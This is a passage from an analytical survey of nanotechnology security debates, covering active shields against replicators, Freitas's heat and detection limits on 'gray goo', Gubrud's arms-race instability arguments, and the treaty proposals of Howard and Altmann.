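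Software is another problem, because a laser that can hit a missile can hit a satellite as soon as someone changes the program. Other countries would therefore need to inspect the system continually, not just when it was built. The same goes for shield machines. If they can take apart a replicator, they can probably take apart the machines of a rival's shield. Two countries that each deployed a shield might find the shields attacking each other.

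### Drexler's reasons for expecting defense to win

Drexler admitted that nobody could yet describe the threats or the shields in any detail. He based his confidence mostly on biology, where cells use molecular machines against viruses and bodies use cells against bacteria. Life has survived a billion years of such conflict. He acknowledged that defenses had often failed, but thought the successes showed that defense was possible.

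Immune systems do show that defense against replicators is possible, but they set a low standard for protecting the only biosphere there is. They improved because animals with worse ones died, and they still fail. HIV attacks the immune cells themselves, and an imported fungus killed nearly all the mature chestnut trees of the eastern United States within about fifty years. A species can survive such losses if a few members live, and natural parasites rarely benefit from killing every host, but a weapon could be designed to leave no survivors. The human body also takes about a week to mount a full response to a new germ, which would be far too slow against machines that double every hour.

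Drexler also argued that defenders fight on home ground. They know the territory, have stockpiles and prepared positions, and can call on allies, just as an immune system can draw on the resources of the whole body. This helps once a fight has begun, but the attacker chooses the time and place, so the defender has to watch the soil, the sea floor, the air and every living body at once. Home ground is also little help against a large bomb, a more ordinary version of the problem that the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg (1998) raised on the Extropians' email list. He asked what personal defense, usable in daily life, could save someone from half a ton of ammonium nitrate explosives.

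Drexler's most ambitious argument was that if automated systems did engineering a million times faster than people, one year would give the leading force a million years' worth of design work. But a rival that got the same systems a month later would have had more than 900,000 years' worth by the end of that year. The leader would be about 83,000 years ahead, which would matter only if there were still important things to discover. The argument works best if the leading force has already kept its rivals from getting comparable tools. Drexler did assume this, which makes the shield easier to build but means that the hardest political step must come before the shield exists.

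### What a delay costs

Suppose that replicators double every hour and that nothing limits them. In a day they grow by a factor of about 17 million (2^24), so one gram becomes about 17 tons. Defenders who arrive after 12 hours face about four kilograms, and those who arrive after six hours face only 64 grams. Doubling the defending force makes up for only one hour of delay, so early detection matters much more than strength.

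Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the Texas company Zyvex, examined the practical limits on replicators in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He estimated how fast they could consume the living world and whether anyone would notice in time. He thought such machines were highly unlikely to arise by accident, because they would have to digest almost every kind of living matter and designing them would take a long, deliberate effort.

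Freitas estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds, ten times faster than Drexler's. If copying speed were the only limit, the descendants of one such machine could convert the whole biosphere in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. But they would also have to spread, and a wind of ten meters per second would take about a month to carry them across the whole planet from one release point, or about 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced points. Distance therefore offers good protection against an accident but little against a planned attack. Scarce elements could also slow the machines, since existing designs needed so much sulfur that copying might take up to 41 times longer, though a designer could probably choose other materials.

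### Why heat would give the replicators away

Heat is the most important limit on replicators in Freitas's paper. With the methods engineers could foresee, making a kilogram of diamond-like machinery would release about 100 megajoules, roughly as much as burning five kilograms of wood. By Freitas's figures, an Earth four degrees Celsius warmer would radiate about 10^16 watts more into space. The biosphere has a mass of about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, so converting it at 100 megajoules per kilogram would release 5 × 10^23 joules. Radiating that heat away at 10^16 watts would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months. Replicators could go faster only by making the Earth hotter. Even if they heated the surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about 12 days.

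Freitas chose four degrees because he thought it was near the threshold at which climate measurements would immediately detect the change. He concluded that a fast spread would quickly show up as heat, while one slow enough to avoid thermal detection would take many years, leaving plenty of time to respond. Plants would partly grow back in the meantime, and he estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year to outpace this regrowth.

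The 20-month estimate depends heavily on the assumed energy use of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler had suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might one day reduce this to 0.1 megajoules, which would let the replicators finish in about 14 hours with the same warming. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and noted that plants, after eons of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. His assumption was reasonable for early machines, but a lasting safety policy would have to consider more efficient ones.

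Heat also does not slow the replicators while there are few of them. In one of Freitas's examples, the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds and the Earth's average temperature stays at or below 27 degrees Celsius. They reach the heat limit only when their total mass is about 50 million tons. Ignoring the time needed to spread around the world, a single machine could multiply to that mass in under two hours. The remaining 17 doublings would then take about seven months. Defenders would have that time to respond, but they would have to clear 50 million tons of replicators from the whole planet.

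Freitas gave a rule for the size of the defending force. To hold the mass of replicators steady, the ratio of defenders to replicators by mass must equal the time it takes a defender to find and disable one replicator, divided by the time it takes a replicator to copy itself. If finding and disabling a replicator takes a minute and copying takes an hour, one ton of defenders can hold about 60 tons of replicators steady. But finding a replicator would be quick in the middle of a swarm and could be very slow when only a few were left in a forest.

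### Plankton, dust and lichens

Some replicators could grow on something other than living things and attack the biosphere later. Freitas worked through several such cases.

"Gray plankton" would live on the sea floor, feeding on methane deposits and dissolved carbon dioxide, and then move onto land in huge numbers. Freitas calculated that instruments could detect their heat when they weighed only 20,000 tons, less than a billionth of the carbon available to them. This seems much too optimistic. He assumed that the heat would pass through still water, so that a flow of 0.005 watts per square meter would create a temperature difference of one degree across 100 meters of depth. Elsewhere in the paper he gives the Earth's natural heat flow as 0.05 watts per square meter. By the same reasoning, that flow should make the bottom of the sea ten degrees warmer than the water 100 meters above it,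 but it doesn't, because moving water carries the heat away. Direct sampling of the sea floor, which he also suggested, looks more promising.

"Gray dust" would float in the air, build copies of itself from carbon dioxide, water vapor and nitrogen, and run on sunlight. The smallest version that could survive ultraviolet light long enough to keep multiplying would be about half a micrometer across and would copy itself in about 46 minutes. It could darken the sky completely in two days. Instruments of the time could detect a 1% change in sunlight, but only about three and a half hours before the sky went dark. Very sensitive dust monitors might detect the machines at one hundred-millionth of that number, giving about 14 hours of warning.

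Freitas proposed cleaning the air with defenders that could not replicate. Each would carry a piece of an extremely fine net, and together the pieces would cover the Earth and sink through the atmosphere, catching the dust. Launching 88 kilograms from each of a million sites would be enough. He also considered how to keep the dust from escaping inside insects and birds. One sweep would take about 24 hours, though, and the sky could go dark long before it finished. He described a version that could filter the air in about 15 minutes, but it would need 10,000 times as much netting. His best point for the defense is that the machines need sunlight, so darkness would stop their exponential growth and the defenders could then catch up.

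"Gray lichens" would grow on bare rock, using silicon, aluminum and iron in place of carbon. They would also depend on sunlight, and Freitas calculated that they would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of all living things. Regular ground sampling should detect them well before then.

### A deliberate attack

Freitas considered purely destructive attacks a more serious threat. A sensible attacker would first let the replicators multiply in secret, then have them stop copying and start killing. While the replicators were still multiplying, the defenders would have three advantages. They could prepare large stocks beforehand, they could concentrate on fighting while their targets also had to copy themselves, and breaking a complicated machine takes less effort than building one. Once the killing began, only the stocks prepared beforehand would remain a full advantage.

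In one example, five trillion machines, each two micrometers across, kill a person in one second by drilling through the body. A single milligram of them would need about 60 years to do the same damage, so monitors able to detect a milligram would have ample time to find them. This reassurance applies only to drilling, because an attacker who could build these machines could presumably load them with poison. Botulinum toxin can kill an adult in doses far below a milligram.

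Freitas made three recommendations:

1. an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves, with exceptions for biology and computer simulations
2. continuous infrared observation of the Earth's surface by satellite, to look for unexplained hot spots
3. a long-term research program on defenses, followed by direct sampling of land, sea and air as the technology developed

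The moratorium would still allow replicators that depend on outside instructions, which he regarded as inherently safe. It would have restricted almost no work in 2000, since nobody could build what it prohibited. The satellites would have been useful for climate research in any case.

The programmer Hal Finney had several concerns about the paper, but in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) he thanked its author for putting hard numbers into a debate that had too often been about generalities. According to the online magazine Edge, the officials responsible for President Clinton's nanotechnology initiative had already received the paper.

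### Joy's objection that a shield could attack life

Bill Joy reread Drexler's book in 1999, after a colleague told him that molecular electronics had become practical. In his 2000 Wired essay, he called some of Drexler's safeguards naive. He worried that a shield might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. Later that year he replied to Freitas that a shield appeared "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it. Freitas and Merkle quote this remark in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

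Joy's objection fits Drexler's own comparison to the immune system rather well, since autoimmune diseases are common in people. It is strongest against a shield whose machines can copy themselves, because a fault in one of them could then spread. Freitas preferred defenders that could not replicate, and a fault in those could do only as much damage as the existing machines were capable of. A satellite that detects heat could not attack anything. But a force that can't replicate might run out during a large attack, and then someone would have to choose between losing and switching on the factories to make more. Drexler had expected to use replicators to build his shields in overwhelming numbers, but this does not require the shield machines themselves to replicate in the wild. Joy's objection tends to blur this distinction.

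### Marlow's superswarm

John Robert Marlow (2004) rejected active shields as "seemingly suicidal" in *The Superswarm Option*, an appendix to his thriller *Nano*. He took them to be weapons of mass destruction controlled by a nonhuman intelligence that would have to be infallible and might never exist. Drexler expected AI to help design shields, but he compared the shields themselves to white blood cells, which act automatically without being intelligent. Marlow was therefore probably attacking a more extreme version than Drexler had proposed.

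He also considered and rejected nuclear weapons. A missile would take too long to arrive, nobody would have time to check whether the alarm was real, and the blast might carry a surviving replicator elsewhere. He concluded that only other tiny machines could respond in time, and that they would have to already be everywhere.

His "superswarm" would fill the air, the oceans and the ground. Each member would constantly signal that all was well, and its neighbors would attack if the signal stopped or weakened, so an enemy could not win by jamming the sentries or by destroying them before they raised the alarm. Scouts would also travel to changing locations to report, so a missing or false scout would reveal an intruder. During an attack the swarm would multiply, using the enemy's atoms and any nearby material the enemy could otherwise use. It would have no central command, so healthy parts could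 destroy any part that broke down or fell under hostile control.

The silent alarm is a clever idea, but a storm, a volcanic eruption or a transmitter fault could weaken the signals and start exponential growth with no enemy present. Marlow thought that false alarms would do little harm because the machines would take apart only hostile replicators and selected lifeless material. That assumes every machine recognizes its targets correctly while copying itself as fast as it can. Without a central command, the swarm is harder to seize, but nobody can switch it off, and a mistake in the shared program would affect every machine.

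Marlow wrote that if the superswarm went wrong on a large scale there would be "no stopping it". He thought implementing the plan was clearly insane, but that failing to implement it was probably more so. He offered it for discussion and improvement, and thought colonizing other worlds was the surest way to survive. The superswarm is an active shield without the advanced AI, but with most of the danger that Joy complained about. Its defenders multiply in the open, which Freitas had tried to avoid.

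Marlow also saw that the superswarm could not exist until after the threat had appeared. He suggested putting the first laboratories at remote sites, each with a fusion warhead that would go off if replicators escaped. It's hard to see how this would work against an enemy that built its first assembler somewhere else.

### Freitas's defense of shields over bans

Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, expanded an argument that he and Merkle had made two years earlier. He wrote that a ban on all research would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups that would otherwise build defenses, leaving nothing to stop the weapons once they were developed.

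Freitas proposed banning the most dangerous systems and regulating the rest according to their risk, as governments already do with drugs, chemicals, explosives and aircraft. For example, anyone can buy a highway flare, but only a few countries may have nuclear explosives. Manufacturers could make replicators safe by having them depend on instructions broadcast from outside and on synthetic "vitamins", as Drexler had also suggested. Freitas accepted that some people would break the law, so he also wanted monitoring and defenses already in place.

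This answers the complaint that he relied on a ban after saying that bans fail. A narrow ban leaves people most of the benefits, so fewer of them have a reason to break it, and the shield deals with anyone who still breaks it. His use of ordinary safety as a model is weaker. Fire services have extinguishers for small fires and aircraft for forest fires, and each level of response can deal with what the one below it missed. This works because even a very large fire leaves most of the world standing, but against a replicator that can eat almost anything, the last level can't fail even once.

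To show that bans backfire, Freitas quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who argued that Britain's 1875 law against private experiments with explosives and rocketry explained why German missiles hit London instead of British missiles hitting Germany. A law from nearly seventy years earlier can hardly explain that by itself. The example is also awkward for a supporter of shields, because nobody in the Second World War could shoot down a V-2 rocket in flight.

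The strength of Freitas's main argument depends on where dangerous knowledge comes from. If irresponsible groups could develop replicators on their own, stopping the responsible ones would leave the world undefended, but if they would mostly copy published research, a pause by the leaders would slow the attackers too. In late 2003 Joy said that people should do whatever they could to "give the good guys a head start". Christine Peterson agreed in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today*, and Freitas presented the remark as an admission. But a head start can be useful without a shield, and Joy did not withdraw his objection to shields in that remark.

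### A shield that watches everyone

A worldwide shield would have to look for replicators wherever someone might hide them. Freitas estimated that examining every cell of every plant, animal and person about once a year would take 10^21 monitoring machines. Together they would fill a cube ten meters on a side and use about 10 gigawatts, roughly 0.1% of human power generation at the time. He also described closer monitoring for people, in which a hundred billion machines in each body would check every cell once a day.

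The surprisingly low cost of such a network makes the political problem worse. The network would give governments most of the equipment for the surveillance that Drexler feared in 1986. Infrared satellites would be far less intrusive, but they would be of little use against an attacker who kept the replicators few and cool until the last moment. Monitoring would have to reach further into homes, laboratories and bodies to detect attackers who hid better.

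Lewis (2009) discussed this problem in an essay on self-replicating nanotechnology, quoting Drexler's view that advancing technology would eventually make terrorism easy to suppress and that "the great struggle will be to keep this power from suppressing too much more". Lewis also described a Foresight Institute project on open-source sensing, which aimed to improve security and environmental monitoring from the bottom up while protecting privacy and civil liberties. The institute's later *Defend Against Physical Threats* returns to shields and calls them "multipolar", meaning that power is spread among many holders.

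Public designs and many separate owners would make it harder for one government to misuse the sensors in secret, but they would not settle who decides which machines are dangerous enough to destroy. If every owner decided separately, some shields would probably attack machines that other owners considered harmless. A common list of dangerous machines would need an authority that every owner obeyed.

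## Why a nanotechnology arms race looked unstable, and the treaties proposed

Active shields would take years to build after the first assembler, which would leave time for an arms race. *Unbounding the Future*, by Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, describes an arms race that begins among friendly countries. The Foresight Institute has put the scenario online.

### A race among allies

In the scenario, Japan leads because it has invested in long-range civilian research since the late 1980s. Europe is second. The United States is third because it has neglected schooling for decades and its companies have planned no further than the next quarter. Trade disputes have soured relations, so the government-funded Japanese laboratory that builds the first molecular manipulator has no foreign researchers and keeps its methods secret. This secrecy hardly slows the others, and a French laboratory soon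 builds an assembler that works on somewhat different principles. A project funded by the US Department of Defense succeeds a year later. Both the French and American projects also keep their methods secret.

In the story, the first products are sensors, electronic devices and scientific instruments, some of them worth buying even at a hundred dollars per molecule. Designers already have plans for assemblers that could make the same devices for less than a trillionth of a dollar. Military strategists then play out wars with such machines and "come away shaken". They keep finding more ways for whoever is ahead to strike every opponent first and safely. Defenses seem possible, but not in time. The powers have been allies for years and none is especially hostile, but military planners have to worry about what other countries could do, whatever those countries intend. The story ends with neither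 the negotiators nor the weapons developers ahead.

The choice of Japan reflects the worries of the time, but the mechanism would work just as well with another country in the lead. The weakest step is from commercial secrecy to plans for attack. Britain and France have each had nuclear weapons for decades without arranging their forces around a surprise attack by the other. The scenario also requires a first strike that its planners believe to be safe, but this is asserted without an explanation of how such a strike would work.

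In November 1995 Admiral David Jeremiah, a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised a similar worry at a Foresight conference. He said that molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons" to change the balance of power. *Nano-tech*, an article listed by Stanford University, quotes this and his warning that uninformed policymakers might restrict commercial development while people outside the restrictions gained "an irrevocable advantage". The German physicist Jürgen Altmann writes in *Military Nanotechnology* (2006) that Jeremiah also foresaw robots with artificial brains fighting for countries that were short of soldiers or unwilling to lose them.

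Jeremiah's warning resembles Drexler's argument against local bans, and it is a much weaker objection to a treaty that binds all the leading powers. Thomas Vandermolen of the US Navy later warned against leaving the technology uncontrolled, which he compared to giving every country nuclear reactors on the assumption that none would build weapons. The Foresight Institute's *National security implications of long-term nanotechnology* quotes the comparison.

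### What an hour's delay would cost

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland supplied the analysis that the 1991 scenario lacked. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he expected self-replicating production to cause two kinds of instability known from Cold War strategy. In arms-race instability, each side has reason to speed up because building faster than its rival brings a large advantage. Crisis instability arises when the large advantage of striking first gives each side reason to attack early.

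He had little interest in exotic weapons. A germ programmed to kill people, he argued, is useless against an opponent whose military operates without people, and killing is easy in any case. The hard thing, he wrote, is "to kill with impunity when your enemy is well armed and numerous". His argument is therefore mostly about quantity.

In an ordinary arms race, a country that orders more tanks a few months after its rival loses little by the delay. Gubrud thought that self-replicating production systems might copy themselves in as little as 15 minutes, in which case each lost generation would leave a country behind by about two to one. A country that started an hour late would lose four generations and be behind by about 16 to 1 (2^4) for as long as both sides kept doubling.

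If each side begins with one kilogram of machinery, the leader has about 1,000 tons five hours after it starts, when the rival has about 66. Gubrud thought that even a few-to-one imbalance might let a surprise attack succeed, so neither side could safely wait for proof that the other had begun. A weaker country would have reason to start first, in secret, and use its lead before losing it, while a stronger country would have reason to attack at once if it saw a rival growing fast.

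A country that feared a late start could keep more machinery in reserve, since sixteen kilograms instead of one would make up for the lost hour. But its rival could then want 256 kilograms, and an arms race would have begun without either country intending it. Gubrud doubted that a huge gap between the weapons countries had and the weapons they could cheaply make would last long.

The danger depends heavily on the copying time. At Drexler's later figure of 10,000 seconds, a country that started an hour late would be behind by only about 1.3 to 1. It would have to start 11 hours late to be behind by 16 to 1.

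Growth would also reach its limits early. Gubrud said the race would slow as each side exhausted its matter and energy, perhaps within hours, and energy would probably run short first. After five hours and 45 minutes, the leader in the example has about 8,400 tons, roughly the weight of one destroyer. At Freitas's 100 megajoules per kilogram, doubling that in another 15 minutes would release heat at nearly a trillion watts, about a tenth of the power humanity used at the time. If neither country can exceed a trillion watts, each eventually adds a steady ten tons per second. The rival reaches that rate an hour after the leader, and a day later the leader is only about 4% ahead.

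More efficient machines would delay this limit, but the 16-to-1 advantage would probably still last only hours. Its short duration would do little to reduce the danger, because a leader who knew the advantage was about to disappear would have to use it quickly or not at all.

### Mingled forces at sea and in space

Gubrud thought that if both sides reached their limits without a war, the worst danger would be in places nobody owns, where the two forces would be mixed together.

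During the Cold War, missile submarines made a first strike less tempting because nobody could find them all. Gubrud expected swarms of tiny sensors to make it impossible to hide anything as large as a Trident submarine. Small armed machines from both sides would fill the sea, each within reach of its opponents. If each machine could copy itself in 15 minutes, their number could grow eightfold in 45 minutes. That would halve the average distance between neighbors in the same volume of water and shorten the time needed for a strike.

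An attacker could send its machines an encrypted order shortly before the chosen moment, so that they all struck at once. The other side could program its machines to strike back, but many would be hit before any warning arrived, because a warning cannot travel faster than light and relaying it adds further delay. The problem would be worse in orbit, where some weapons could act at or near the speed of light. Along land borders, missiles would leave the defender a few minutes. Gubrud even considered that an attacker might tunnel through the rock and try to blow up the enemy from below.

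He put no number on the advantage of striking first, but it would not have to be overwhelming. If two forces are equal, a surprise attack that disables half of one puts the attacker ahead by two to one, and one that disables three quarters makes it four to one, which is in the range Gubrud considered dangerous.

One reason to doubt this is that forces at home would survive a battle in mid-ocean, so winning it might not win the war and might only provoke a nuclear reply. Another is that countries could agree to keep their machines apart. Gubrud admitted that a commander might hope to confine the fighting to contested zones, but he thought that in such a large and tense confrontation "a war would find a way to start itself". That is a guess about human behavior, but a reasonable one given the history of the Cold War.

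### Could nuclear weapons still deter?

Deterrence works if an attacker expects to be destroyed in return. Gubrud described several ways nanotechnology could weaken that expectation. Machinery built by assemblers could dig deep shelters for an entire population, perhaps within days. Cheap interceptors, made in almost any number, could shoot down some of the missiles in a limited attack. Insect-sized devices could enter another country unseen and disable its weapons at a set time. Finding these devices might be the victim's last warning, and it would be hard to tell whether they were there for ordinary spying or to start a war.

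Any of this could be destabilizing, even if it worked imperfectly, if it led a government to believe it could win a nuclear war, or led a rival to think the government believed so. Even shelters, which protect people, would alarm other countries. Gubrud suggested that Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, would feel free to build shelters, and that nuclear powers might then feel forced to build their own.

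A country that feared its deterrent was weakening could build more warheads. Countries had built about 125,000 since 1945. Gubrud estimated that a state with the resources of the United States could produce hundreds of thousands by conventional means, and possibly millions with nanotechnology. Since radiation would probably damage very small machines, countries might also build bombs designed to contaminate whole regions. Deterrence might then survive in a much more dangerous form.

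Gubrud expected nuclear weapons to deter attack until nanotechnology was very refined, but concluded that deterrence would become obsolete. These claims are consistent if they refer to different periods, and he worried most about the time between them. He compared that time to the 13 years between the first Soviet bomb in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. For much of those years the United States was prepared to deliver a massive first strike, and intercontinental missiles then cut warning times to minutes. A nanotechnology race could bring several such changes in quick succession.

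### Why Gubrud expected no safe lead

Drexler had hoped that the democracies could get far enough ahead to act calmly. In 1997 Gubrud thought that nobody had a lead. Research toward assemblers was spread over universities and companies around the world, and none was close to building one. He thought a race would start once assemblers looked about five years away. He expected the cost to rise steeply the earlier a country tried to get them, so the United States would have to spend a great deal to gain a few years, while countries that could not afford a crash program might be not far behind. He named the United States, Japan and Europe as the leading competitors, with Russia, China, India and Israel also in the race.

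This is harder to fit with his own arithmetic than he acknowledged. If an hour matters, countries that get replicators a year apart are not getting them at nearly the same time. A year contains about 35,000 periods of 15 minutes, so the first country could reach its limits thousands of times over before the second one started. Gubrud answered that the leader would hold back because other countries' nuclear weapons would still deter it. He also doubted that democratic politicians would attack a large country without provocation, even if it had no nuclear weapons. He disagreed with Drexler about this as well as about how long the lead would be. Drexler had predicted that a leader would probably use its advantage to stop opponents from catching up.

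A nanotechnology arms race is bad for stability even if its leaders usually hold back, because several armed powers then face one another. If leaders usually don't hold back, everyone has good reason to fear coming second. Gubrud thought the fear of a one-sided advantage was the most compelling reason to expect a race, even though he considered such an advantage unlikely.

He was scathing about American military planners who took superiority for granted. In his view, the 1991 victory over Iraq, which had no allies and technology a generation old, was no guide to fighting an equal. The assumption of superiority persisted at a US government workshop in December 2001. According to Altmann, the workshop's national security group claimed that combining nanotechnology with biology, computing and cognitive science would give the United States an overwhelming advantage and make war less likely, without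 considering how rivals would react.

Gubrud also expected the economic reasons for peace to weaken. If each country could make what it needed from local materials, trade would shrink, and many people would lose their jobs. It would also become practical to exploit the oceans, Antarctica and space, and countries would quarrel over who owned them. He thought these disputes were the most likely to turn even democracies against each other.

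### Gubrud's remedy

Gubrud accepted that a ban on using assemblers to make weapons is easy to dismiss as unverifiable, much as Drexler had dismissed a ban on research. But he argued that the most threatening part of the race would be the sheer mass of weapons, and that governments could verify a more useful promise not to produce such masses or prepare the facilities for them. Countries would allow this verification by letting treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory.

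The arithmetic of the race partly supports this idea. Although a kilogram of replicators is easy to hide, a factory complex that uses a trillion watts would be hard to conceal. Yearly inspections would be useless against a buildup that takes six hours, so the monitoring would have to be continuous. It could help even if the monitors had no power to punish cheating. If they raise the alarm within 15 minutes and the other side can respond immediately, a cheater gains a lead of 2 to 1 instead of 16 to 1, which removes much of the reason to cheat. However, every country would need to keep its own replicators ready.

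Gubrud expected countries to leave a weak control system as soon as a serious crisis began, so he wanted a strong one in place while they were at peace. He recognized that this would be politically difficult, because only people who fear war naturally support arms control, and there are fewest of them when agreement would be easiest.

For the present, he recommended a general treaty against placing or testing destructive devices in orbit and against targeting objects in space from the ground. He also wanted countries to complete nuclear disarmament and to settle who owns resources in the oceans and space before anyone could exploit them.

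Gubrud's support for nuclear disarmament is in tension with the rest of his argument, which relied on nuclear weapons to restrain the first country to get assemblers. He knew this, but still thought it inexcusable to leave civilization exposed to nuclear war when the major powers had so little to fight about. If countries gave up their nuclear weapons and assemblers arrived before a common security system was in place, however, the leading country would face less restraint than in any of his other cases.

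His final goal was an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime". He distinguished this from a world government that could become a tyranny. Countries would build up shared laws and norms by mutual agreement, and each would keep control of laws and customs within its territory. This arrangement limits what the system would govern but leaves open who would command its forces. If members kept large armies, they could break away in a crisis. If they gave up those armies, the common system would hold nearly all the world's military power, and an agreement about local customs would be a weak defense against it.

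### Howard's treaty for "inner space"

In 2002 Sean Howard, the editor of the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, outlined what a treaty might contain. His article is now online as the Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and Howard wanted an equivalent for "inner space", the world of atoms and molecules. He expected the first serious problem to be improved chemical and biological weapons. He thought terrorists could get new weapons of mass destruction only by stealing from advanced research funded by rich countries.

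Howard thought governments had to choose between regulating nanotechnology and abolishing it, so he sketched two treaties. His regulatory draft adapts the Outer Space Treaty almost clause by clause. It would ban every kind of nanotechnological weapon but leave peaceful research open to all countries. Governments would be responsible for their companies' work, pay for damage abroad and report their activities to the United Nations. Other members could inspect any nanotechnology facility with reasonable notice.

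The abolition draft would prohibit all nanotechnological exploration and engineering. An Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would verify compliance worldwide and could refer violators to the UN Security Council. Members would have to accept challenge inspections. In the preamble, Howard called nanotechnology "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", words that the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi had used about the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

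He offered both drafts to start a debate and raised several objections himself. Inspectors would struggle to tell defensive work from offensive work, and companies would want to protect their secrets. Governments would hardly know what to regulate if they acted at once, and by the time the dangers were clear, it might be too late to control them.

Altmann was much harsher and called the approach grossly inappropriate. He could not make sense of the promise of "free access to all areas of the nanosphere". Space launches are expensive, rare and visible from thousands of kilometers away, whereas people can work on atoms and molecules almost anywhere. The abolition draft also ignored a century of existing science, including microelectronics and molecular biology.

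This criticism seems right. Howard quoted a dictionary definition of nanotechnology as work below 100 nanometers, and by Altmann's figures the smallest features on computer chips reached 100 nanometers in 2003 and were due to reach 90 in 2004. A strict ban would have stopped the next generation of chips without restricting bombs. The regulatory draft has a different weakness, which is its provision for advance notice. Such notice makes sense for a base on the Moon, but a laboratory could use it to remove a sample smaller than a drop of water.

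Howard also asked governments to at least begin discussing the subject. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had listed new types of weapons of mass destruction among its topics since 1978, but it was deadlocked, and he did not expect it to take up the work.

### Altmann's limits on particular weapons

Altmann worked at the University of Dortmund and had studied arms control verification since the 1980s. He and Gubrud published a paper in 2002 on the risks of military nanotechnology, calling for technology assessment and preventive control. Altmann (2005) then set out his own detailed program in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*. He left out molecular manufacturing for lack of space, although he thought people should take it seriously because it did not obviously break any law of nature.

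Preventive arms control means limiting a weapon before anyone deploys it. Altmann's examples of missed chances were the hydrogen bomb, the long-range missile and the missile with several warheads, all of which were very hard to reduce once countries had them. Researchers would first study a technology and its likely military uses. They would then ask whether it threatened existing treaties and the laws of war, military stability, or people and society, and finally design limits that inspectors could verify. Altmann applied this process to a long list of possible weapons and recommended limits in seven areas.

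| Area | Proposed limit | Main means of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered sensors | Ban on self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 cm | On-site inspection with magnifying equipment |
| New conventional weapons | Ban on metal-free small arms and on missiles smaller than 20 to 50 cm | On-site inspection |
| Changes to the body | Ten-year moratorium on implants and other changes without a medical purpose | Possibly inspection of clinics and surgery records |
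| Armed vehicles without crews | Ban on reusable ones; failing that, a human decision before each use of a weapon | Observation from outside |
| Very small robots | Ban on mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 cm, with a few exceptions such as surgery | On-site inspection, with portable microscopes |
| Space weapons | Complete ban | Radar and telescopes, with inspection before launch |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Existing bans extended explicitly to artificial agents | Existing chemical inspections and a new biological protocol |

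Most of these limits concern things an inspector can see, such as size or the presence of a gun. Altmann avoided rules about what was inside a machine because checking them would be intrusive and often impossible. His fallback rule for armed robots, which required a human operator to approve each attack, had this problem. Changing the software could remove the requirement, so he accepted that inspectors could not verify it in advance.

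Altmann's approach partly addresses Drexler's complaint that nanotechnology research has no natural stopping point, because it would let research continue and ban certain products. The size limit would cover toys and hobbyists' robots as well as weapons, but Altmann found few civilian uses that needed machines below the limit.

The politics were less promising. When Altmann wrote, the United States had already mounted Hellfire missiles on its Predator drones, a practice the ban on armed vehicles would have required it to give up. Armed drones have since become routine, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have used small ones in very large numbers, so it is too late to ban these weapons before they are deployed.

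Altmann thought that close visual inspection would mostly be enough as long as robots smaller than about a millimeter were impractical. Assemblers would be thousands of times smaller, so his proposals suit the weapons states were likely to build in the next 20 years much better than they suit the replicators Drexler and Gubrud feared.

Altmann addressed replicators in his reply to the Foresight Institute, which opposed a treaty because the few who evaded it would gain the advantage. He pointed out that no treaty has ever had perfect verification, so by that reasoning countries could never limit any weapon. He argued that the proper test is whether undetected cheating would be more dangerous than having no limits. He added that the countries the United States feared most were not leaders in high technology, and that without international rules every capable country would work on military uses.

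The test is sensible, but replicators make it much harder to pass. A few hidden missiles hardly matter between countries that own thousands, but a hidden kilogram of replicators could multiply enough to matter a great deal within a day. A treaty could pass the test only if it detected growth very quickly, which would again require Gubrud's continuous monitoring.

Altmann's conclusion about the long run was close to Gubrud's. He thought controlling small, widespread technologies would require inspections so thorough that armed forces could no longer keep the secrets they depend on. National armies would then stop providing reliable security. He hoped countries would respond by strengthening international criminal law and gradually moving toward an international monopoly on legitimate force.

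### The military programs that governments actually had

The feared race can be compared with Altmann's survey of what governments were doing in the early 2000s. The US Department of Defense spent $70 million under the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and had $243 million for 2003, nearly a third of the initiative's funding. The Army gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $50 million over five years for an Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies. The institute's guiding vision was a battle suit that would stop bullets, detect poisons and stiffen around a wound.

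The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency also funded researchers who steered rats with electrodes in the animals' brains and used signals from monkeys' brains to move a robot arm. Another American program aimed to keep soldiers alert for seven days and nights. Most of the work was on biology, smaller electronics, stronger materials and better sensors. None of the projects Altmann describes was an attempt to build an assembler.

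Other countries were doing far less than the United States, as far as Altmann could tell. Britain's defense ministry spent about £1.5 million on nanotechnology research in 2001. Sweden was starting a program, and Germany had paid for little more than a study. Altmann estimated that the United States was spending between four and ten times as much as the rest of the world combined, and was probably in "a virtual arms race with itself". He concluded that the United States could hold back for a considerable time without falling behind, and could use that time to negotiate.

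The estimate is least reliable for Russia and China, where accuracy matters most. Altmann found no reliable figures for either country, so he assumed that they devoted about the same share of their military research budgets to nanotechnology as Britain and France did, which gave $2 million for Russia and $1 million for China. A secret program could have been many times larger without showing up in his total. Even so, an American lead of some size seems very likely.

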